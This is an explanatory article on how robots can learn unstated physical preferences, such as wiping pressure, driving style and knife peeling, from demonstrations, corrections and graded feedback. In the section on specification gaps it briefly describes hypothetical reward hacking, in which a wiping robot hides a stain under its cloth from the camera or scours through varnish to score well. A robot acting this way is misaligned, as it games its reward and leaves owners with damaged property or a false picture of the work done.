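# Teaching robots the physical preferences that people cannot put into words

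## Background: skills people cannot describe, and how robots are taught

A person wiping a kitchen table presses hard on a dried coffee ring, lightly over loose crumbs, and hardly at all where the varnish is worn. Most adults do this well without thinking about it, but few could tell an engineer how much force they use in newtons (one newton is roughly the weight of a small apple). A robot doing the same job needs some way to determine how hard to press at every instant.

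A few words, such as "wipe the table", are enough to tell a robot which task to do. It is much harder to explain how to do it, including how much force to use, how to time the movements, and how to keep people nearby comfortable and safe. These details may well determine whether anyone wants the robot in their kitchen. Researchers therefore look for other evidence of how people want the task done. They record people doing it, let people push the robot or take over from it, take measurements from people's bodies while the robot works, and collect comments on how it is doing.

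### Knowing how to do something and being able to say how

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully state. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the philosopher Michael Polanyi gives the example of a cyclist who can ride without being able to explain how he keeps his balance, and who may even have a completely wrong theory of it.

Polanyi explains this by where people direct their attention. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular acts to keep it going. He knows these acts only through what they achieve together. If he switches his attention to the acts themselves, he rides worse, just as a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball. The same applies to tools. A rower feels the blade tearing the water, while the pressure of the oar on the palm stays in the background. A robot's designer would like to know the load on a person's fingers as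 she wipes a table, but on this account she feels that load far less than the grit under the cloth.

The quantity can still be measured. A force sensor under the cloth could measure it in newtons, and Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. He doubted only that a learner could assemble the skill from such fragments without also finding the knack of coordinating them.

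Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) had drawn a related distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is the case. Ryle imagined a good chess player who tells a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player memorises them all but still plays badly, because he cannot see which maxim fits the position. Another maxim about when to use the maxims would not help, since he could misapply that one too, and so on without end. For Ryle, acting intelligently is doing "one thing in a certain manner", without a separate act of consulting rules.

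Philosophers still dispute whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a revival, over the past twenty years or so, of the view that it is. In a standard objection, a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a student that he could swim that way too. The student now knows a true fact about how to swim, but he still can't swim. Defenders of the view reply that he has the fact in the wrong form, and that a swimmer grasps it in a "practical" way. Critics find this notion of a practical grasp obscure. Both sides agree that the student can't yet swim, so the dispute matters less for training robots than it might seem.

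Polanyi and Ryle argued mostly from examples. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, tested the claim on catching, where researchers broadly agree on the signal that guides the movement. When a ball comes straight at them, catchers adjust their running so that their angle of gaze keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Reed and colleagues asked 18 people, who all rated themselves above average at ball games, to imagine a ball thrown from 20 metres away and explain how they would know whether to run forwards or back. Only one, a physics graduate student, mentioned the angle of gaze, and he worked it out on the spot and got its use wrong. Some of the others credited "experience". The rest described a method based on the highest point of the ball's flight, which a catcher facing the ball cannot pick out.

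Imagining a catch is a weak test of what people know while catching, so in another of the experiments people answered the question immediately after a real catch, by choosing from a list of descriptions. Many still failed to recognise the right one, and some confidently chose descriptions that would have guaranteed a miss. The result is striking because anyone can tell whether their gaze is moving up or down, yet these people did not know that they were using that signal.

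### Why a preference goes unstated

Sometimes people are not aware of what they are doing. Polanyi cites an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch so slight that they could not feel it. Interviewing them would not have revealed the twitch, which the experimenters could observe only by amplifying its electrical signal a million times.

In other cases people know what they want, but words are too coarse to describe it. Polanyi's example is the human face. We recognise a friend at a glance, yet almost any description of that friend would fit millions of strangers. British police at the time had witnesses build a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, and even the finished picture served as only one clue among others. An instruction to wipe "firmly" is similarly imprecise because it covers a wide range of forces. Someone who cannot describe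 the right wipe may still recognise it when a robot performs two and asks which was better.

A preference can also depend on too many circumstances to list in advance, even if people could describe any one of them. The right pressure for wiping a table varies with the finish, the age of the stain, the wetness of the cloth, whether the table wobbles and whether a full glass is standing on it. A longer list helps only so much because, as Ryle's chess player shows, somebody still has to judge which item applies. A robot that lacks this kind of knowledge probably needs experience with many tables more than a finer measurement of one.

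Having a skill is also different from having a preference about how someone else uses it. The difference is easy to miss at the kitchen table, where one person usually has both. A patient who has had hundreds of injections may know exactly what a good one feels like without being able to give one, while the nurse who gives it doesn't feel the needle. A recording of the nurse's hands would capture the skill, but it would capture the patient's preference only as far as the nurse has learned to serve it. A robot could learn something about the preference from the patient's wince or request to go slower, but almost nothing about how to hold a syringe.

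### Policies, rewards and two ways of training

A policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. A wiping robot's policy takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs the next small movement of the arm, many times a second. Engineers can write a policy by hand, and programmers have controlled force for decades. Generalist AI, a company that trains robot models on recordings of people handling objects, therefore overstates the difficulty a little when it calls everyday physical skill "difficult to describe, impossible to program", a claim that also suits its business. *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (Xie and Correll, 2025) reviews one common method, in which the arm behaves as if a spring joined it to a target position. The force equals the spring's stiffness times the distance to the target. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and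 a target 5 millimetres below the tabletop, the robot presses with 5 newtons. If the table is 5 millimetres higher than expected, the force doubles. The engineer can set all of these numbers, but no textbook lists the values that a particular person would want on a particular table.

The alternative is to learn the policy from data. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large pretrained model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. VLAs are the main kind of embodied foundation model, the robot counterpart of the models behind chatbots. In an April 2025 survey, Xie and Correll found that these models learned from images, language and the positions of the robot's joints or hand, but not from force. Their example was Google's Gemini Robotics, whose developers had recorded 2,000 to 5,000 episodes of each of six tasks without force data. Smaller, more specialised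 policies did use touch, and the survey covers 25 such works. A model trained without force data can learn what a clean table looks like, but it has only indirect evidence of how hard anyone pressed to clean it.

Imitation learning trains a policy on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task, either directly or by steering the robot. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, adjusts the policy to make its actions as close as possible to the recorded ones, typically by minimising the squared difference. Nobody has to define success, but the policy may do badly in situations that the recordings do not cover.

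In reinforcement learning, a robot or a simulation of it learns by trial and error. A rule called a reward function gives each attempt a number, and training changes the policy to raise that number. A reward function learned from data, often from human judgements of which behaviour was better, is called a reward model. Behaviour cloning tends to copy the demonstrator, bad habits included, so training on a person who presses with 8 newtons tends to produce a robot that presses with about 8 newtons. Reinforcement learning can settle on a force that no human ever used, which is useful only if the reward function is right.

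Inverse reinforcement learning combines learning from demonstrations with learning from rewards. It searches for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then trains a policy on that function. This treats what people do as evidence of what they want, and the same idea extends to other kinds of feedback.

### Four kinds of feedback, one hidden preference

Besides demonstrations, a robot can receive corrections, physiological signals and language feedback. A person corrects a robot by pushing it or taking over control while it acts. Physiological signals are measurements of the body, such as brain activity or energy use. Language feedback tells the robot how to act or judges how it acted. Corrections and language feedback, though different in form, can both be evidence about the reward function that the person would endorse if they could write it down.

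Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave this idea a general form. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, whether or not the person thinks of it as choosing. The probability that a person picks feedback c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

Here ψ(c) is the robot behaviour that the feedback implies, r is the hidden reward of that behaviour, and ∝ means "in proportion to". Dividing the expression by its sum over all the options gives a probability.

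To use the formula, one has to decide what options the person had and what behaviour each one implies. For a demonstration, the options are all the motions the person could have made, and the implied behaviour is the motion they made. For a push on the arm, the options are all the pushes they could have given, and the implied behaviour is the robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point. Switching the robot off is a choice between letting it carry on and having it stay where it is. For an instruction, the options are the other things the person might have said. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. A robot that takes the alternatives into account will not interpret the instruction that way, because a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

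β (beta) measures how reliably a person picks the better option. Suppose a firm wipe gives someone one more unit of reward than a light one. At β = 0, she picks between them at random. She picks the firm wipe 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5, and the percentage approaches 100 as β grows. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the person settles for an option that is "good enough". The further below the best option she is willing to go, the lower β is.

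When the formula is used to infer preferences from behavior, β sets how much a robot should conclude from what it sees. Suppose a robot starts out undecided between two hypotheses: the person prefers firm wiping by one unit, or light wiping by one unit. At β = 1, one firm choice raises its confidence in the first hypothesis to 73%, and three in a row raise it to 95%. At β = 5, a single choice is nearly conclusive. If the designer sets β too high for a clumsy or tired person, the robot will mistake her slips for preferences. Each kind of feedback can have its own β, and if the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still applies the formula to demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch, with β as the "rationality parameter".

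The formula has weaknesses that matter a good deal for physical preferences. It allows for random error but not consistent error, so it cannot distinguish a person who always presses harder than she means to, as people do in some experiments, from one who likes hard pressing. The set of options it assumes a person chose from is also a guess. If someone steers a robot with a joystick too crude for gentle contact, a robot that assumes she chose a heavy touch will wrongly learn that she prefers it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge both the risk of guessing the options wrongly and the larger risk that a robot with a mistaken model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

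Physiological signals, such as heart rate, are the hardest feedback to fit into Jeon and colleagues' scheme, because it treats feedback as a choice and people do not choose their heart rate. Jeon and colleagues analyze no bodily signals, and they do not expect the scheme to cover everything. A designer who wants to use heart rate has to assume how it relates to the reward, because the formula does not specify that.

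### When the reward leaves something out

In practice, r is often a weighted sum of features, such as whether the robot reached its goal or crossed a rug. Feedback can reveal the weights, but only for features that someone included in the sum.

Suppose a designer rewards the wiping robot for the share of the tabletop that looks clean to a camera. A wipe at 5 newtons and a wipe at 40 newtons can both earn the full reward, because the reward does not depend on force. The owner, however, also wants the varnish intact. A specification gap is the difference between what a person wants and what the feedback or reward expresses, and here it includes how hard the robot should press.

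A specification gap may do no harm for a long time. A policy cloned from gentle people will probably stay fairly gentle. But reinforcement learning on the camera's score doesn't reward gentleness, so if heavy pressure lifts stains more reliably, training will push the policy towards it. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward by exploiting a specification gap, without doing what the person wants. For example, the robot might leave its cloth over the coffee ring so that the camera no longer detects a stain. Scouring through the varnish to remove the ring is a less obvious case, because the table does end up clean, but it exploits the same reward and the owner would be no happier.

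Jeon and colleagues suggest treating even a hand-written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, which is less reliable outside the settings where the designer tested it. For example, a cleanliness reward tested on a steel workbench, where extra pressure does no damage, doesn't show what the designer would want on varnished pine. A robot that keeps track of this uncertainty can press lightly until it learns more. A penalty for any force above 10 newtons would protect the varnish, but it might also prevent the robot from removing the coffee ring.

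## Pressing and driving: when people's actions misstate what they want

Behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning both assume that people's actions show what they want. Either method can go wrong if people don't do what they mean to do, or if they want a machine to behave differently from how they behave. Experiments in which people press each other's fingers give evidence of the first problem, and driving experiments give evidence of the second.

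### Matching a press

When two children trade blows, each often insists that the other hit harder. Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, argued that both may be honestly reporting what they felt. They tested six pairs of people. Each person rested their left index finger in a moulded support, under a light motor-driven lever with a force sensor on top. The motor started each trial by pressing one person's finger with 0.25 newtons. That person then pressed for three seconds with their right index finger on the sensor above their partner's finger, trying to match the force they had just felt. The two then took turns pressing back in the same way. Neither knew the other's instructions.

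The force rose in every pair, by 38% per turn on average and by 3.2 newtons over eight turns. People who were all trying to press equally hard ended up pressing more than ten times as hard as the motor had.

To find out why, Shergill and colleagues tested another 12 people. The motor pressed on each person's left index finger with a force between 0.5 and 2.75 newtons, and the person tried to reproduce it. People consistently pressed too hard when they used their right hand to press on the same finger, but came much closer to the original force when they used a joystick to control the motor.

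The proposed explanation is that the brain predicts how the body's own movements will feel and discounts that part of the sensation, which makes outside touches stand out. Moving a joystick doesn't normally press on the other hand, so the brain has no good prediction of that pressure. The timing of the effect supports this explanation. *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive* builds on earlier findings that a tap on the left finger feels weaker when it coincides with the person's own tap on a sensor above that finger, but not when it arrives 300 milliseconds later.

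The result for people tested alone has held up well. In *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025) added 93 new participants to 28 from an earlier study and reanalysed three older datasets. Two of the original researchers were on the team, so this is not a fully independent check. When matching a force on their finger, people pressed about 1.61 times as hard when they pressed directly as when they used a slider to make a motor press for them, so a press felt about 38% weaker when they made it themselves. In one of the older datasets, the ratio rose from 1.45 in young adults to 1.97 in older ones.

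The finding that force escalates between partners is less secure. In *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016) started some exchanges at forces as high as 10 newtons. Sixteen pairs sat side by side with a curtain between them. Their exchanges settled at roughly 2 to 3 newtons, because people pressed too hard when copying weak forces and too lightly when copying strong ones. Shergill's pairs always started from a quarter of a newton, so their force may simply have been rising towards that level.

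Another 15 pairs sat face to face, and 22 of those 30 people pressed much more lightly than their partners had, so the force died away. Takagi and colleagues do not dispute that the brain discounts the touch it causes, but this discount should have been the same with and without the curtain, so it cannot explain the difference on its own. They suggest the partner's gaze or closeness may have mattered because the pairs were strangers.

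For a robot, a consistent error of this kind is worse than clumsiness. Suppose a person's reward falls with the square of the distance between the force F and an ideal force F\*. The formula from Jeon and colleagues then becomes

P(F) ∝ exp(−β · (F − F\*)²)

which is a bell curve centred on F\* with a variance of 1/(2β). A person who wants 2 newtons but presses 1.61 times too hard produces a curve centred on about 3.2 newtons instead. Setting β lower makes the robot less confident, but its best estimate stays at 3.2. More recordings don't help either. Averaging a thousand presses removes the variation from one press to the next and leaves the robot more certain of the wrong force.

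Dividing every recorded force by 1.61 would not be a safe correction, because the factor varies from person to person and comes from people pressing on their own fingers. Someone pressing on another person can rely only on the feeling in their own fingertip, which is a poor guide to whether the other person's skin is sore. Takagi's results suggest that in this case even the direction of the error depends on how strong the force is and whether the two people can see each other.

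People did much better with a joystick, so steering a robot through one might reduce the problem. But they used the unfamiliar device for only a few minutes. An operator who has steered the same robot for months may well learn to predict its touch, and the discount could return.

### Driving and being driven

People can drive exactly as they intend and still dislike the same driving as passengers. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a simulated 9.6-mile route, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. The students later rode as passengers through parts of the route in four simulated cars. One drove aggressively, one defensively and one in the style of another participant. The fourth replayed the student's own driving. Basu and colleagues did not tell the students this, and they changed the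 scenery and smoothed out some wobbles to keep the students from recognising it.

They scored every style for defensiveness by averaging measures such as the gap to the car in front, how far from a junction braking began, and the speed in turns. The styles that students rated highest for everyday use tended to be significantly more defensive than their own. However, only nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own in any of the four test tasks. The preference for more defensive driving was clear in two tasks: changing lanes around a slow car while another approached fast, and stopping at a light before turning left. In a simpler lane change, several students had left more room than the defensive car did, and these students tended to choose a bolder style. One of them objected that the replay of their own driving left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

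The students also rated how closely each car resembled their own driving. On each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify their actual style. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. The students may instead have liked a ride first and then decided it resembled their own driving, since they rated preference and similarity in the same interview. Either way, if a developer had asked these students whether they wanted a car that drove like them, they would probably have said yes, and the developer would then have recorded the wrong driving style.

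The simulator did not move, which makes speed harder to judge, and 15 students is a small group. But studies with better equipment have had similar results. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 32 people rode along a winding rural road in a simulator with a motion system. Software controlled the speed, so the styles differed only in steering. On a ten-point scale, people gave an average comfort rating of 8.40 to a passive style, which cut corners less and reacted more clearly to oncoming trucks. They gave 7.06 to a replay of their own steering, secretly recorded earlier. Even a car that stuck to the middle of the lane scored 7.92, and only a sporty style scored lower than the replay. The replay may have scored low partly because it reproduced drivers' small steering errors along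 with their general style.

Other researchers have let people set the driving style themselves. Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that 14 people chose automated driving that was slower and smoother than their own and kept further from the car in front. The automated driving was also better centred in the lane, but lane position does not appear among the settings they could adjust, so some of the difference probably came from the controller. Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025), in *From Manual to Automated Driving*, made a cleaner comparison by looking only at following distance. Their 28 participants generally wanted adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead, to leave more room than they left themselves, though how much more depended on their driving style.

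One likely reason is that a driver knows when the brakes are about to come on and a passenger doesn't. In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics on Driving Style* (2023), Vasile, Seitz and colleagues asked 42 Mercedes-Benz employees to rate their own driving on a five-point scale from calm to sporty. Their ratings averaged 2.62 from the driver's seat and 2.90 when they imagined sitting beside the driver. Passengers of automated wheelchairs have a similar problem. *Future Path Presentation to Passengers of an Autonomous Wheelchair Using Vibrotactile Feedback* describes an experiment by Hashimoto and colleagues in which showing passengers where the wheelchair was about to go reduced their stress. This resembles the finger experiments, where a press felt weaker to the person who could predict it, but nobody has shown that the two effects share a mechanism.

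If so, there are two rewards to learn, one for driving and one for being driven, and recordings of someone driving are evidence mainly about the first. One remedy is to ask people to demonstrate the ride they want, which Vasile and colleagues tried on a motorway near Stuttgart. The employees drove half the route as usual and the other half as they would want an automated car to drive. The two halves barely differed, averaging 0.38 and 0.36 on a scale where higher numbers mean more aggressive driving.

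These people later rode in a car that averaged 0.18. It was presented as automated, although a safety driver took over for about a quarter of the time. Of the 42 people, 26 picked its style as one they would want. Many of them seemed able to recognise a ride they liked, even though they had not demonstrated it when asked.

Other evidence points the other way. In the same experiment, people whose own driving resembled the car's rated it more comfortable than people who normally drove more aggressively did, 2.26 against 1.83 out of a maximum of 3. Everyone in the first group was a fairly calm driver, though, so they may have liked the car's style because it was calm rather than because it was familiar. Peng, Wei, Solernou and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*. They compared three automated styles with each participant's own driving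 over 24 sections of British road in a moving simulator, and found that similarity in speed, lane position and some other measures made the ride more comfortable. In a thesis on the same subject, Peng adds that matching people's sideways jerk, meaning how abruptly sideways acceleration changes, might make the ride less comfortable. So a car could reasonably copy a person's speed without copying how they steer.

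Calmer driving is also more valuable in some situations than in others. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), participants continuously rated their comfort while a car drove in a calm or a dynamic style, with or without a pedestrian. The pedestrian did not affect the lowest comfort people reported with the calm style, but people were least comfortable when the car drove dynamically with a pedestrian present. Some participants trusted the calm car more after it had braked in good time.

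Some developers, including Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *STAGE*, still assume that people want their own style. They train a system to identify a user's style as a single number. Since the user enters the number, someone who wanted a calmer ride than their own could presumably ask for one.

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that instead learns from what drivers do while the car controls its own speed. When a driver presses a pedal to change the speed, the algorithm assumes the driver reacted late and too strongly. If the driver takes over for 60 metres, the algorithm starts the change about 30 metres earlier on the next trip. It also sets the speed roughly halfway between the car's planned speed and the driver's, so someone who sped up from 50 to 60 kilometres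 per hour gets about 55, and can press the pedal again if that is still too slow.

In a simulator, 43 people were more satisfied with this version and intervened less often. Schwager and colleagues compared it only with a car that did not adapt, so the experiment does not show whether it would do better than a car that copied each person's own driving.

### Demonstrations by professionals

Developers could record nurses or chauffeurs instead of ordinary people. These professionals have spent years seeing how others react to what they do, so their actions should already take some account of what the other person feels. They are also used to working in a way that suits someone else.

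Basu's experiment gives this idea some support, because the defensive car was following a demonstration by someone who had driven that way on purpose, and the students often preferred it to their own driving. The Mercedes employees, asked to do something similar, drove as they always did, so it probably helps to have a clear idea of what to aim for. Even so, in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu calls the belief that experts demonstrate the best possible driving an implicit assumption.

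The closest test with trained drivers is *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?* (Peng, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers drove 27 people over 60 around Delft in a van that the passengers believed was driving itself. One of four drivers, trained to accelerate and brake gently and to keep well away from other traffic, sat behind a partition. In interviews afterwards, the researchers found both psychological comfort and physical discomfort. Careful driving evidently did not prevent all discomfort, but it is hard to say how much of it the drivers caused, because the passengers saw the road only on screens and there was no comparison with untrained drivers.

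The evidence is thinner still for touch, because none of the force-matching experiments above compared skilled carers with other people. They do suggest that practice alone is not enough, because everyone has a lifetime's experience of touching their own hands and the error is larger in older adults. Unlike the participants, carers have had years of complaints and thanks from the people they touch, which may well correct the error. But seeing the other person is not a reliable guide by itself, since most of Takagi's face-to-face partners pressed too lightly, which would be a fault in a massage.

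A good carer also adjusts to each patient. If one patient flinches and she loosens her grip, a recording of her hands will show the lighter grip but not the flinch. A robot trained on many such recordings could use an average grip on everyone.

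## Peeling with a knife: demonstrations and graded results

Peeling is easier to judge than a carer's work, because anyone can look at the peel afterwards and see whether it is thin and came off in one piece, while a recording of a carer's hands leaves out how the patient felt. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) first trained a robot arm to imitate a person's strokes, then tuned it using an expert's grades of the peels those strokes had produced.

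An ordinary peeler's frame holds the blade at a fixed depth and angle. With a knife, the robot has to control both as the surface curves away. Cutting too deep wastes flesh, and cutting too shallow lets the blade slide off.

The arm carried the knife on a mount with a force sensor behind it and two cameras nearby. Ten times a second, the learned policy set a new target position for the knife, but it never set the force directly. A springy controller, like the one in the table-wiping example, pulled the arm towards that target and gave way when the fruit pushed back. It updated 500 times a second.

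### Recording a stroke

Lin and colleagues tried several ways of collecting peeling strokes on cucumbers, making ten strokes with each. They graded every peel from 0 to 9 and counted anything above 3 as a success. A planner that traced the cucumber's surface from a depth camera, while a person corrected the knife's angle from a keyboard, succeeded on two of its ten strokes. An operator steering the arm with virtual-reality controllers also succeeded on two, and the controllers were too unsteady for fine cutting.

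A SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that an operator pushes and twists to move the knife in any direction, worked much better. All ten strokes succeeded, with an average grade of 8.5 and a time of about 46 seconds each. Holding the arm and guiding it by hand was far quicker, at 13.8 seconds a stroke. All ten strokes succeeded again, with an average grade of 7.2.

When Lin and colleagues had the robot replay ten hand-guided peeling strokes on its own, none succeeded, even after they extensively adjusted the controller's settings. The recordings captured the knife's path but not how readily the person's arm had yielded when the blade met a firm patch, or how hard they would have pushed back if it had drifted. People stiffen and relax their muscles without thinking about it, and the researchers could not recover the right stiffness from the data.

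Some arithmetic shows why the path alone is not enough. Suppose the person pressed with 3 newtons at some point in the stroke. A controller with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre has to aim 3 millimetres beyond the recorded path to press equally hard, and one with a stiffness of 500 has to aim 6 millimetres beyond it. A robot that aims at the recorded path itself stops pressing as soon as it gets there. If a sensor measured the force during the demonstration, an engineer can work out a better target:

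target = recorded position + force ÷ stiffness

*DexForce* (2025) similarly uses measured contact forces to correct hand-guided demonstrations of six tasks, including unscrewing a nut and opening an earphone case. Policies trained on the corrected actions succeeded 76% of the time on average, while policies trained on the uncorrected ones almost never did. So hand guiding can work if the recording includes the force.

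It still did not work for peeling. Lin and colleagues had based their replay settings on a similar method, which Xie and Correll describe in their survey. Hou and colleagues used that method to make a robot yield in the direction of the measured force and stay stiff in other directions, and the robot successfully wiped a vase. But the stiffness values come from rules of thumb, because a force reading measures how hard someone pressed, not how they would have reacted to a bump. A slightly wrong value probably does less harm when wiping a vase than when cutting under the skin of a cucumber.

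The SpaceMouse avoids the guesswork. The operator moves the target while watching the knife, and the same controller that will later carry out the policy's commands turns each target into a force. The operator compensates for the controller's stiffness by eye, and the recorded commands include that compensation. However, the operator cannot feel the cucumber. Lin and colleagues present the comparison as a test of these methods on their own equipment, not as a general ranking. A controller with a different stiffness would presumably need new recordings.

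### What the policy learned from the strokes

The final policies learned from 50 cucumber strokes, 150 apple strokes and 200 potato strokes, which use up about 33 potatoes. They were diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into an action like those in the recordings. On potatoes, success rose from 10% with 40 strokes to 60% with 100 and 80% with 200.

Cucumbers were easy enough that imitation alone produced good peels every time. On potatoes, Lin and colleagues also tested which inputs the policy needed. Removing the force readings lowered success from 80% to 60% and the average grade from 5.9 to 5.2. They made only five attempts with each version, so the difference in success is one attempt. When the policy received colour images instead of greyscale ones, all five attempts failed. They suggest that greyscale makes the policy rely on the potato's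 shape instead of its surface texture.

The version without force readings still ran on the springy controller, which reacted to contact 500 times a second whatever the policy received. The test therefore shows only that the policy may not need force readings when another part of the robot is already handling the force, not that force hardly matters in peeling.

### Turning a peel into a number

To tell the demonstrator's good strokes from the poor ones, Lin and colleagues had one expert grade the recordings in two ways.

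The expert first graded thickness, giving each half-second of a stroke one of six labels: below nominal, nominal, slightly above nominal, above nominal, excessive, or not applicable. The researchers then assigned each label a score, which for apples was 1.0 for nominal, 0.8 for slightly above nominal, 0.3 for above or below nominal, and 0 for excessive or not applicable.

The second grade, from 0 to 9, covered the look of the whole peel. A long, thin peel got 9, a medium-length thin one 8 and a long, thick one 7. A short, thick peel got 4, which still counted as a success. Grades of 1 and 2 meant that the blade had gone too low or too high. The researchers converted this grade to a value between 0 and 1 and gave it to every moment of the stroke. On apples, the combined reward was

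r = 0.85 × thickness + 0.15 × overall look

except where the thickness value fell below 0.1, in which case that value was the whole reward. On potatoes the two weights were 0.75 and 0.25.

These numbers depend on several decisions about what makes a good peel. One is that a medium-length thin peel is better than a long thick one, though a bartender who wants a garnish might well disagree. Lin and colleagues say they aim to match one fixed idea of quality and leave differences between people to later work. They also say the second grade captures smoothness, continuity and defects, but the short descriptions of its ten levels are mostly about length and thickness.

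The researchers then used the grades to train a reward model, a small neural network that predicts r from what the robot sensed and did. The model can score strokes that nobody has graded, which saves labour. For pairs of strokes held back from training, its ranking matched the expert's more than 90% of the time.

To improve the robot, Lin and colleagues froze the original policy and trained a second small network, called a residual policy, to add a correction to each action. Training minimised the average of

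w × (correction − (recorded action − original policy's action))² + λ × correction²

The first term rewards the residual policy for closing the gap between what the original policy would do and what the person did. The second keeps the corrections small, and λ sets how small. The weight w, which is proportional to exp(β × r), sets how much each recorded moment counts. If β is 5, a moment with a reward of 1 counts about 12 times as much as one with a reward of 0.5. If β is 0, every moment counts equally. The engineer picks this β, unlike the β in Jeon and colleagues' formula, which describes how reliably a person chooses.

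The rewards in this kind of tuning only changed which parts of the existing recordings the arm imitated most closely. The arm did not try new strokes and collect rewards for them, so it had far less opportunity than a robot trained by reinforcement learning to discover a trick for scoring well.

### When half the reward was missing

Lin and colleagues tuned the apple and potato policies with the thickness reward alone, with the overall look alone, and with both. They made five attempts with each version on each food.

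| Tuning | Apples: success | Apples: average grade | Potatoes: success | Potatoes: average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Thickness only | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Overall look only | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| Both | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |

On both foods, tuning on half of the reward gave fewer successes than no tuning. The untuned policy imitates every stroke equally, so it learns whatever the demonstrator was careful about, including qualities that nobody graded. Tuning weights moments by their reward, so the policy could lose those ungraded qualities.

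For example, one recorded apple stroke is perfectly thin but breaks off early, and another is slightly thick but runs the full length of the apple. With the thickness reward alone, each moment of the first stroke earns 1.0 and each moment of the second earns 0.8. At β = 5, each moment of the broken stroke counts 2.7 times as much as a moment of the complete one, so the robot would learn to prioritize thin cuts over complete strokes.

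The overall grade has the opposite weakness. It gives every moment of a stroke the same value, so a wobble halfway through an otherwise excellent peel counts as much as the rest. A robot tuned on this grade alone isn't shown which parts of a good stroke made it good.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment gives several reasons to doubt that it is complete. One is that the second grade contributes little on apples, where it can change the reward by at most 0.15. In the example above, adding it narrows the broken stroke's advantage from 2.7 times to about 1.9 times but doesn't reverse it. It would be surprising if so small a change in the weights were enough to raise success from 40% to 100%.

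The apple policy tuned on the grade for overall look averaged only 1.4 on that grade, where 1 and 2 mean that the blade was at the wrong height. It seems to have lost the basic ability to keep the knife in the skin. It had not learned to exploit the grade, since that should have produced peels that looked good but were wrong in some other respect.

Other results suggest that the tuning itself was fragile. Lin and colleagues tried five other ways of using the same complete reward:

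- dropping the low-scoring moments altogether instead of giving them less weight
- scoring each moment relative to the average for its stroke
- adjusting the original policy directly, without a residual policy
- training a new policy from scratch
- using a reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-term value of each action from the recordings

Every one of them failed on all five apples. On potatoes, their success rates ranged from 0% to 80%, so none did better than the untuned policy. Since a complete reward can also ruin an apple policy, and in five different ways, the collapse with half a reward may have little to do with the missing half. Lin and colleagues point out that apples are slippery and sharply curved and tolerate only a narrow range of thickness, so a slightly worse policy tends to fail outright.

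Each policy was tested on only five apples, so most of the differences between them could be due to chance. The thickness-only policy and the untuned one differ by one success and have the same average grade, which is no evidence of harm. The untuned policy succeeded three times and the look-only policy never, but if the two were equally good, all three successes would go to the untuned policy about one time in twelve. The improvement from 60% to 100% with the full reward rests on two failed apples, and both failures would fall to the untuned policy by chance more than one time in five. The only apple result in the table that is unlikely to be chance is the gap between the full-reward policy, with five successes, and the look-only policy, with none.

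The comparison therefore shows that tuning on human grades can destroy a skill the robot already had, and that one recipe using both grades did not. It does not establish that the missing grade caused the damage. Repeating the training several times with each reward, and testing each result on a few dozen apples, would give much better evidence of whether it did.

### Judging the robot by the scale that trained it

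Lin and colleagues used the same 0 to 9 scale to train the robot and to measure its success. This is a reasonable way to check whether the tuning worked, but it cannot reveal a fault in the scale. If the grades leave out something a cook would care about, so does the final score. A more convincing test would be to have other cooks, who know nothing of the scale, choose which peel they prefer.

The tests also included foods that the tuned robot had never practised on. The abstract on the project page for *How to Peel with a Knife* claimed that policies transferred to other kinds of produce "while maintaining over 90% success rates". The revised paper reports lower success rates. In ten attempts each, the cucumber policy succeeded on 50% of zucchini, the apple policy on 90% of pears and the potato policy on 80% of daikon radishes. Some other transfers failed, including cucumber to apple and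 potato to cucumber.

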